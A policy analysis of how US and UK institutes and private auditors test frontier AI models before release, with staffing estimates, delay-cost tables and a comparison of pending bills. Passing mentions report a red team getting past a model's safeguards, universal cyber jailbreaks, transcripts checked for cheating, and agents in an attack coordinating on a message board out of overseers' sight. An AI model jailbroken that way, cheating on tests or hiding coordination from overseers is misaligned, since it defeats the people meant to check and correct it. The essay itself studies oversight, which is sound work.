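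These American figures exclude the NSA, whose spending on its AI security centre is secret. The NSA director decides which models count as covered under order 14409, so the agency's share could exceed CAISI's whole budget. The figures also exclude specialists other departments lend through the TRAINS Taskforce. The British figure has similar gaps, since GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory pay for their own experts. The ratio of five or eight to one therefore compares only the two institutes, and nobody outside government can work out the ratio between the two countries.

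### Staff and pay

DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff. Transformer says AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests CAISI has about 30. The American budget request would roughly double that with 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. The highest salary among the new posts is $169,279.

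Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. Britain competes for the same people. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. His team got past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A government institute can't match private-sector pay, so its best offer is probably the chance to do this kind of work on unreleased models, in direct contact with the people who can fix them.

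Security clearances slow American hiring further. About 250 prospective employees of CISA, the cyber defence agency, were waiting for clearance in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. CISA is much larger than CAISI, but new CAISI staff also need clearance to work on classified tests.

Computing seems to be a smaller constraint than people, at least for cyber tests. A median run of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $429. Eighty runs, enough for a reasonably precise success rate, would cost about $34,000, or a fifth of a senior CAISI salary. Building the range took AISI five months. Neither institute publishes a full account of its computing or secure facilities. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, which has national security resources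 and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

### Leadership and conflicts of interest

CAISI had three leaders in 2026. Collin Burns was director for four days before Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him in April. Fall resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report by The Information that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If CAISI has about 30 staff, the move would take about a tenth of them. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

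AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has left, and Henry de Zoete has replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim director, as head of the institute. AISI is also moving to a different department. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

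Burns was reportedly removed because he had worked at Anthropic, and that work did create a conflict of interest. A former employee may own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. The usual remedies are to make officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. The second rule would keep a director from Anthropic out of testing about four of the nine largest American releases of 2026, but a deputy could handle those tests.

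The administration did not apply a general rule against people from AI companies. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety when Transformer described the institute that summer. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The timing fits that explanation, since the removal came a month after the Pentagon had acted against the company. A strict ban would also have excluded some of AISI's leaders. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and AISI has hired other senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

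Most people with recent experience of building frontier models gained it at the companies, so a government that excludes them will have trouble finding testers who know where to look for problems. But under Kratsios's tours of duty, a tester who expects to return to industry in two years may be assessing a future employer, and selling shares does not remove that conflict of interest.

Governments can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, announced in the same Treasury package as AISI's extra money. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but ministers would have more to lose from a dispute with either company. Anthropic has also promised computing power for American government research, which raises the same concern.

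### How many reviews could each body run at once?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released or announced at least nine major closed models between February and November 2026, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one. This estimate assumes 24 reviews a year, to include other developers, smaller models and important updates. It also assumes four weeks per review, which is close to the 30-day maximum in order 14409 and to the upper end of AISI's combined light and standard tests. On average, about 1.8 reviews would then be under way at any time (24 × 4 ÷ 52).

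The estimate assumes that 40% of technical staff are free to test new models while the others do research, build ranges or retest released models. It also assumes that a review needs ten people full time.

| | AISI | CAISI now | CAISI with the 34 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 (official minimum, rounded) | 30 (assumed from Transformer's ratio) | 59 (30 assumed, plus 29 technical posts in the request) |
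| Free for reviews (40%, assumed) | 40 | 12 | about 24 |
| Reviews at once, ten testers each (assumed) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Reviews a year, four weeks each (assumed) | 52 | 13 | 26 |
| Reviews at once if each needs five testers | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Reviews at once if each needs 20 testers | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On the central assumptions, AISI could review all of the year's releases and CAISI about half. The extra posts would give CAISI just enough capacity if launches were evenly spaced, but launches often fall close together. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, so four-week reviews of the two would have overlapped almost completely. A team able to run one review at a time would have had to split its staff or let one model through with little testing.

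Past output suggests that the estimate is rough and could be too low or too high. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between its first joint tests in autumn 2024 and May 2026, or about 27 a year, twice the number in the table, but many of those were probably smaller jobs or tests of models already on sale. AISI tested just over 30 models in its first two years, far fewer than 52 a year, though its staff was growing throughout and much of its work was research. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, not counting any reviews it keeps private.

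The NSA's capacity can't be estimated because its staffing is secret. On the same assumptions, every 25 technical staff there would allow one more review to run at the same time, but the agency also has other work.

### Testers hired by the developers

Companies already pay private organisations to test their models. The company usually sets the terms, including how long the evaluator has, which versions it sees and what it may publish. OpenAI set similar limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Even without pressure from the company, an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid a finding that would delay a launch.

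In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch models during training and internal use, which testing at release misses, and would see abandoned models as well as those headed for release. But the developer would still decide whom to admit and could end the arrangement, unless a contract or a law prevented it. The developer would find it harder to ignore serious findings if the evaluators could report them directly to CAISI or AISI.

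The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, signed by President Trump and six technology companies, calls for internal controls and external auditors. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing", and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up internal evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. One possible answer is that auditors check whether a company follows its own safety procedures while government scientists test what its models can do, though nothing in the accord prevents a company from treating audits as a replacement for government testing.

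State law can at least require an outside check. Illinois will require audits from 2028, by which time, on Tarassenko's estimate, about three more generations of models will have appeared. The independence of those audits will depend on whether developers can choose and pay their own auditors, and their usefulness to the public will depend on how much of each report is made public. California's auditor registry makes it easier for customers and officials to find and compare auditors, but it doesn't fund audits or stop a developer from picking the most lenient firm on the list.

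### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposed taking that choice away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing future work if they reported a serious fault, because developers would not choose their auditors.

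AISI and CAISI also test models, so the federation overstates its case when it says that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. But it doubts that American agencies can stay neutral, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened their independence and expertise. It wants Congress to give government a firm role in overseeing private auditors instead of relying on agencies to do all the testing.

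That argument also applies to the clearinghouse, which would be a federal body. An administration willing to remove CAISI's director over his former employer might pressure whoever assigned the auditors. Spreading the work among several accredited firms would limit the damage, because officials would have to influence more than one. The voluntary fee is a more immediate weakness. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, pay nothing and hire its own evaluator. Congress could make membership compulsory, but that would require the political support that the opt-in design was meant to make unnecessary.

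| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI or CAISI | Taxpayers | Government | Officials and the developer; the public sometimes |
| Evaluator hired by a developer | Developer | Developer | Developer first; others as the terms allow |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the contract | Developer | Evaluators and developer; others as the terms allow |
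| Auditor under the White House accord | Developer, if it hires the auditor | Developer, if it hires the auditor | No system of government monitoring announced |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | Auditor and developer, with government oversight of the auditor |

### Clearances and capacity

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill to require government review, said in November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. He is right about the most sensitive work, because a private tester without clearance can't draw on classified knowledge of weapon-making or run the NSA's secret cyber benchmark.

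The need for security clearance is a weaker objection to private testing in general, because the government can clear contractors as well as officials. The federation has proposed federally funded research centres as assessors under order 14409, and those centres already do defence work. Many tests also don't involve secrets. Searching for jailbreaks, running agents on a simulated network and reading transcripts for signs of cheating mostly need skilled people and enough time with the model.

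The capacity objection applies to the government too. By the estimate above, CAISI would struggle to review two large models at once, and the Associated Press found that the government's ability to check AI systems had fallen behind the systems. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company has an interest in the outcome, since an understaffed institute may take longer to review its models, but it also knows how much work a review involves.

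It would be sensible for government to keep the classified tests and the final assessment of national security risk, and to give outsiders much of the unclassified work, provided that the developer doesn't choose them and government receives their full results. AISI already uses outside help to build tests, as it did with SpecterOps on Zero Energy.

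## What review time costs developers and the public

A shortage of testers delays a release only if the developer has to wait for them. Developers run their own checks in the last weeks before a launch, and government scientists who finish within those weeks don't delay the release. A review can therefore delay a launch by far fewer days than the testing takes.

### When a review adds days

Suppose a developer needs 25 days between finishing a model and launching it, to attack the model's safeguards, repair them and prepare its servers. Government testers who get the model on day 5 and work for 14 days finish on day 19, so they don't delay the launch. If they need 30 days, they finish on day 35 and delay it by ten days.

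An earlier start therefore helps as much as a shorter review. American officials reportedly want a version close to the one customers will get, and every day they wait for it reduces the time their review can overlap with the developer's own work. Order 14409 sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, so a company that finds out late may lose the overlap altogether. Evaluators who already work inside the company can start earliest. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

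David Sacks, who had objected to the 90-day draft, said the 30-day limit would let companies comply without delaying new models. That is true only if they give the government a model at least 30 days before they had planned to share it with partners. The partner stage that follows can delay the public release further, though it adds no delay for a developer that had already planned a limited preview.

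If the testers find a serious flaw, repairing it may take weeks. The developer would have needed the same time if it had found the flaw itself, so the delay is due more to the flaw than to the review. In Britain, AISI's testing delays a release only when the developer chooses to wait for it.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI also estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The table compares both figures with the 14 days of review that some companies wanted, the 30 days in the order and the 90 days in the May draft, assuming that each day of review delays release by a day.

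| Added days | Share of a seven-week lead (49 days) | Share of a four-month lag (about 120 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 12% |
| 30 | 61% | 25% |
| 90 | 184% | 75% |

If a developer with a seven-week lead waits 30 days and its rival doesn't wait, the lead shrinks to 19 days. With a 90-day wait, its model would come out about six weeks after the rival's. Only two of the 17 models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, led for more than 90 days.

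A developer loses much less when reviews delay every leading model equally than when they delay its own models more than its competitors'. If review adds 30 days to every leading model, each one launches a month late and still leads for seven weeks. The public gets each improvement a month later, but progress continues at the same rate as long as developers work on the next model in the meantime.

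The seven-week figure also exaggerates how often the lead changes in ways customers would notice. Epoch counts every increase in score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Customers also don't switch every time the ranking changes. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems that a better rival model would not displace it. If so, a month in second place would cost much less than a month's revenue.

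The four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low. It rises to six months if catching up means scoring strictly higher than the closed model. Epoch AI says the true gap may be wider still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers don't always release their best models. For cyber skills, the subject of order 14409, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. A 30-day delay is about 15% of that lag.

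If the developers of open models work independently, each month a closed model spends in review shortens the time it is available without a free equivalent by a month. If they train on the closed model's answers, the review delays them too, so the gap between open and closed models may not narrow.

### A break-even rule

A review is worth its delay when

p × f × H > c × d

where p is the probability that the review finds a serious flaw the developer would have missed, f is the chance that the developer then fixes it, and H is the harm the fix prevents. On the other side, c is the cost of one day's delay to the developer and the public together, and d is the number of added days. The rule leaves out the testers' wages, which are small next to the other amounts.

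The following numbers are invented. Each day of delay costs $5 million, and developers fix half the flaws that testers report. A 14-day review has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, a 30-day review 12% and a 90-day review 15%. None of the testing overlaps with the developer's own checks. The table gives the expected benefit minus the cost of delay, in millions of dollars.

| Harm prevented by a fix | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
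|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −20 | −90 | −375 |
| $2 billion | +30 | −30 | −300 |
| $10 billion | +430 | +450 | +300 |
| $40 billion | +1,930 | +2,250 | +2,550 |

The best length of review depends mostly on the size of the harm. The harm can vary by a factor of hundreds, whereas raising the chance of a fix from one half to certainty only doubles the benefit of review. No length of review is worthwhile if the harm is $1 billion, but the longest is best if it is $40 billion.

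All three reviews pass the test in the $10 billion row, but passing doesn't justify the 90-day review. Its last 60 days cost $300 million and raise the chance of finding a flaw by three percentage points, which is worth only $150 million. An official choosing the length of a review should ask what testers are likely to find in the extra days.

Officials can't do much about the size of the harm, but they can shorten the delay a review adds. If 20 days of a 30-day review overlap with the developer's checks, the delay costs $50 million instead of $150 million. At $2 billion of harm, the 30-day review then has a net benefit of $70 million, more than the 14-day review has without overlap.

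Real values are hard to find. PitchBook puts Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 million a day. A developer that delayed an upgrade would lose only part of that, because the existing version stays on sale. But c also has to include what the public loses by waiting. The chance of finding some flaw in a model's safeguards may be close to 100%, since AISI reportedly found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. But fixing one jailbreak prevents little harm if an attacker can soon find another or use a different model.

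The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute disagreed mainly about H, which Anthropic thought was close to zero. Reviews aimed at rare disasters are the hardest to judge because nobody has a record of past cases for estimating the harm or its probability.

### Ground lost to Chinese developers

President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he considers critical to global competition, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that AI companies argued against the May draft, saying mandatory testing would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms with no equivalent requirement. In June, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the administration's limits on releases and exports could help Chinese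 rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad.

The evidence on development favours a short review. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and always by at least four. CAISI judged that China's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A 30-day delay would use up a quarter of the smallest gap. It would delay sales more than research, because the developer can keep using the model internally.

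A 90-day delay would use up three-quarters of that gap, so the objection is much stronger against the May draft. It will also get stronger if Chinese models keep catching up. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities had already narrowed by two to three months, which is more than a 30-day review would narrow it.

Foreign sales are harder to protect. The Fable 5 order withdrew a model that foreign customers were already using, and David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought they might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries. A foreign bank can plan around a month's delay to a launch much more easily than around losing a model overnight. Good testing before release should make such withdrawals rarer, though the US government and AISI had both examined Fable 5 before it went on sale and it was still withdrawn.

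### Defenders and patients who wait

OpenAI complained that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from cyber defenders. Early access for trusted partners partly addresses this complaint. In April, Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners. The model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. When a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, even without access to the model.

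People who haven't installed the update may be worse off. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in the browser's source code but had not yet shipped them to users. A head start for defenders therefore works best when it lasts long enough for updates to reach users.

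Defenders outside the chosen group can use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That supports giving hospitals the new model first, but it also makes their inclusion on the partner list more important.

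Milton Friedman argued that the Food and Drug Administration causes deaths by keeping useful drugs off the market. He thought this happened because the public blames officials for approving a harmful drug but rarely for the deaths of patients who were waiting for a useful one. AI testers have a similar reason for caution, since they would be blamed for an attack by a model they had cleared, while few people would notice a medical discovery that came a month late. Delaying a model probably harms patients less than delaying a drug, because doctors and researchers can keep using the previous model, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no treatment.

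Medicines are also a poor comparison because they stay on sale much longer than AI models. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs in about ten months, or six for priority cases. For a drug that sells for ten years, a ten-month review equals about 8% of its time on sale, but the same review would outlast several generations of AI models. Drug researchers can also use trials and medical records to compare deaths from bad drugs with the benefits that patients missed. There is no comparable record of the attacks prevented by fixing a jailbreak.

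Aviation shows the harm that too little scrutiny can do. American regulators let Boeing's staff do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, much longer than any AI review under discussion. But investigators could trace those crashes to a particular system in the aircraft. If a criminal used an AI model to plan an attack, it might be much harder to tell whether a longer test would have prevented the attack.

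### Small firms and trade secrets

A review takes up staff time, which a large company can spare more easily. OpenAI, for example, sent experts to Washington for the review of GPT-5.6. Ten people working on a review for a month would be 10% of the workforce at a company of 100 but 0.2% at a company of 5,000. Harris and Cho wrote in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the restrictions on Anthropic could affect competition among American AI companies more widely.

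The usual response is to exempt small developers by setting a threshold. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but may exempt too many models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order 14110. By these estimates, the order would not have required reports on either model, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cyber skills were only months behind those of the leading closed models. A threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also cover many more companies.

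A capability threshold like the one in order 14409 avoids this problem and still exempts a small company whose models are far from the frontier. The government could also send testers to small developers so that these companies don't have to send staff to Washington.

Thresholds don't prevent favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Thresholds also don't help small customers. Legion Legaltech's Canadian developers were using Fable 5 to build its software when the June order cut off their access, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Legion called the harm existential, though it made that claim in its own lawsuit.

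The Congressional Research Service has warned that reviewers' questions could also expose trade secrets. Order 14409 includes a promise to protect intellectual property, and testers can leave the model's parameters on the developer's servers. A training method may give a company an advantage for years after a launch date or new feature has become public, so reviewers should ask about methods only when a test depends on the answer. What testers remember is harder to protect. A scientist who has examined unreleased models from several companies may later join one of them, and a confidentiality agreement can stop the scientist from taking documents but not from knowing which approaches worked for a competitor.

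### Delays in 2026

The clearest delay linked to government review was the 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6, which lasted about a quarter of the median lead on Epoch's index. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 came after its release, so it shows the effects of withdrawing a model rather than of reviewing one beforehand.

Anthropic has imposed longer delays on itself. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had accepted "costly delays" to commercial release and internal use. Johnson describes a six-week delay to the release of the latest model, but according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the six weeks apply to the early training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January, and the pause in releases is separate. The Scripps News account is more likely to be right, because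 the passage Johnson quotes from Amodei ties the release pause to improving the filters against misuse and doesn't mention six weeks.

Anthropic's six-week delay is longer than the 30-day maximum in order 14409. Its willingness to wait suggests that a leading developer can withstand a delay of that length, even one whose shares began trading less than two weeks earlier. But Anthropic chose the timing and could use the weeks to move staff to safety work, which makes its delay less disruptive than one that officials impose at short notice. The company also hopes that rivals will follow its example, so it has a reason to describe the delay as a sacrifice.

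Model releases since June don't show the "chilling effect" on research that Linthicum predicted that month from the Fable 5 order. Linthicum also said OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue, but the company launched GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 161 in June to 174 in November, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch sometimes revises old scores, but only by a few points, which is too little to explain the rise. Progress might have been even faster without the government's interventions, and a chilling effect that began in June could take more than five months to appear in finished models.

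## Proposals to make review compulsory

The government interventions of 2026 delayed models either because developers agreed to wait or because officials used export controls that Congress had written for other purposes. Members of Congress have since proposed several laws that would require outside review, but none had passed by early December 2026. In 2024, the British government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill.

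### The American bills compared

Four of the proposals in the table would have outsiders test a model before its release: the American AI Security Act, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, and the draft it came from would instead make developers publish their own risk assessments and submit to audits. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with incidents after a system becomes available.

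| Proposal | Models covered | Tester | Time limit | If the government misses it | Power to block | Penalty | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Powerful "covered foundation models" | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Developer may release | Yes, until the developer follows NSA recommendations | None reported | Introduced 10 November; in House committees |
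| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | None for each review | Not applicable | Only against developers that don't take part | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | None reported | None reported | Yes, by the commerce secretary | Civil penalties | Discussion draft of 2 December |
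| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | None reported | None reported | Yes, release needs approval | None reported | Introduced in the Senate 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Licensed private auditors | No review before release | Not applicable | For "imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to $1 million per violation per day | In House committee; under revision |
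| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier models; audits for developers with revenue above $500 million | Licensed private auditors | No review before release | Not applicable | None reported | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Split into separate bills |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million and yearly revenue of $500 million | None | No review before release | Not applicable | Slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | In House committee |

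Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, from July, would also set up a framework for testing models before deployment, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The act's system for reporting incidents would be voluntary.

### Review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before they first release it and before they release a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

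The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that once by another 30. MeriTalk reports that the developer could then generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The recommendations would in effect be conditions for selling the model, so the bill is close to licensing, except that the developer may release it if the government doesn't finish in time.

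With that exception, a slow NSA couldn't hold up a release indefinitely, but if it couldn't keep up, models would go on sale without a completed review, shifting the risk to the public. If the agency did 24 reviews a year, as assumed in the earlier estimate of testers' workload, and each took the full 60 days, it would have about four under way at any time. It could also protect itself by sending developers a long list of precautionary recommendations shortly before the deadline.

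Gottheimer says the bill is needed because voluntary testing can't substitute for national security oversight. He said it was "about making sure" the US can deploy AI safely and "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. President Trump objects to any strong regulation, writing in September that it would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A 60-day delay would matter commercially because it is longer than the median time a model leads Epoch AI's index, but the bill would apply it to every covered developer.

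As a reviewer, the NSA has the advantage of staff with the clearances and hacking expertise that private testers often lack. But it also collects intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so it may want to use a model's hacking skill as well as guard against it. Those aims could conflict when a model finds a valuable software flaw that can't be fixed unless the NSA discloses it.

### Testing by the Energy Department

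Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and training data on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

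The bill requires developers to take part in the programme but does not set a score that a model must reach before release. This makes it compulsory testing rather than licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* overstates the bill by describing it as pre-market approval. A model could show alarming ability on a weapons test and still go on sale unless officials found another way to stop it.

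Supporters of the Energy Department point to its experience in national security research and its supercomputers, some of the most capable in the world. Daniel Ho of Stanford University accepts that testing before deployment is important but told lawmakers it is "not enough". He wants them to add a system for reporting harm after release, like the ones doctors use for side effects. The bill would have the department update Congress every year but wouldn't create a standing reporting system. The bill's computing threshold, the same as in President Biden's order, could also miss capable models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

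### Government evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They released the draft text on 2 December, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. It goes further than the other testing bills in several ways. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, list its main provisions:

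- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release.
- Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders.
- CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, and require a certain level of human oversight in their development.

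The coverage of internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The bill might still not have covered that attack, because it happened during an evaluation, which can come before anything the law counts as deployment. Embedded staff would at least have been in a position to notice the agents' message board in May.

Maloy argues that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs says no other industry polices itself. The liability rule would give developers a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on how good the evaluators are.

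Hashim and colleagues consider this draft the strongest of the three bills they compare, but see timing as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months. If frontier models keep to the pace Lord Tarassenko described, three generations a year, four or five generations would come out before then. The government would need much of that time to hire, since CAISI probably has about 30 staff and couldn't place a useful team in each large company today. Opponents of government discretion also have more to fear from this draft than from a 60-day review, because a power to limit capability growth would let officials influence a company's research as well as its launch dates.

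### Licensing a model or a company

The clearest licensing proposal is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

Schiff gave his reasons in an October speech that MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* summarises. Companies and countries are under pressure to build powerful systems faster than their rivals. A company that takes extra care falls behind, so even one that wants to be cautious struggles to stay that way alone. A licence addresses this by holding every developer to the same rule.

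The usual objections to licensing apply fully unless the law sets a deadline for reviews. Using private testers could shorten the queue, though the regulator would still have to read their reports and decide. Someone would also have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient tester.

Proposals for compulsory review predate the events of 2026. In December 2024, senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the office would have evaluated models for national security risks, and the bill would have banned deploying risky ones. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

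Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress before doing business, and to seek approval again every ten years. The charters are modeled on the licensing of national banks. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities. The proposal is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

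One proposal combines compulsory testing with a rule that would bar a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The ownership rule might limit the power of firms such as Amazon, which sells computing and makes its own models, but it has little to do with whether a given model is dangerous. Combining the two measures gives opponents of breaking up technology companies a reason to vote against the testing as well.

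### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft covered research funding, education and the workforce as well as frontier models, so as a single bill it could have gone to eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors split it up so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The rules for frontier models were introduced as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

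The June draft would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, before releasing a model, to disclose which risks they had assessed, what they had found and what they had done about it. Licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would have checked every six months whether the companies followed their plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) also reports that the draft would have given CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years, ten times its recent annual funding.

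The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber-attack or acted without meaningful human oversight. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike comparable state laws, the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that helped hackers break into a thousand company networks, with each break-in costing $1.1 million, could therefore meet the definition.

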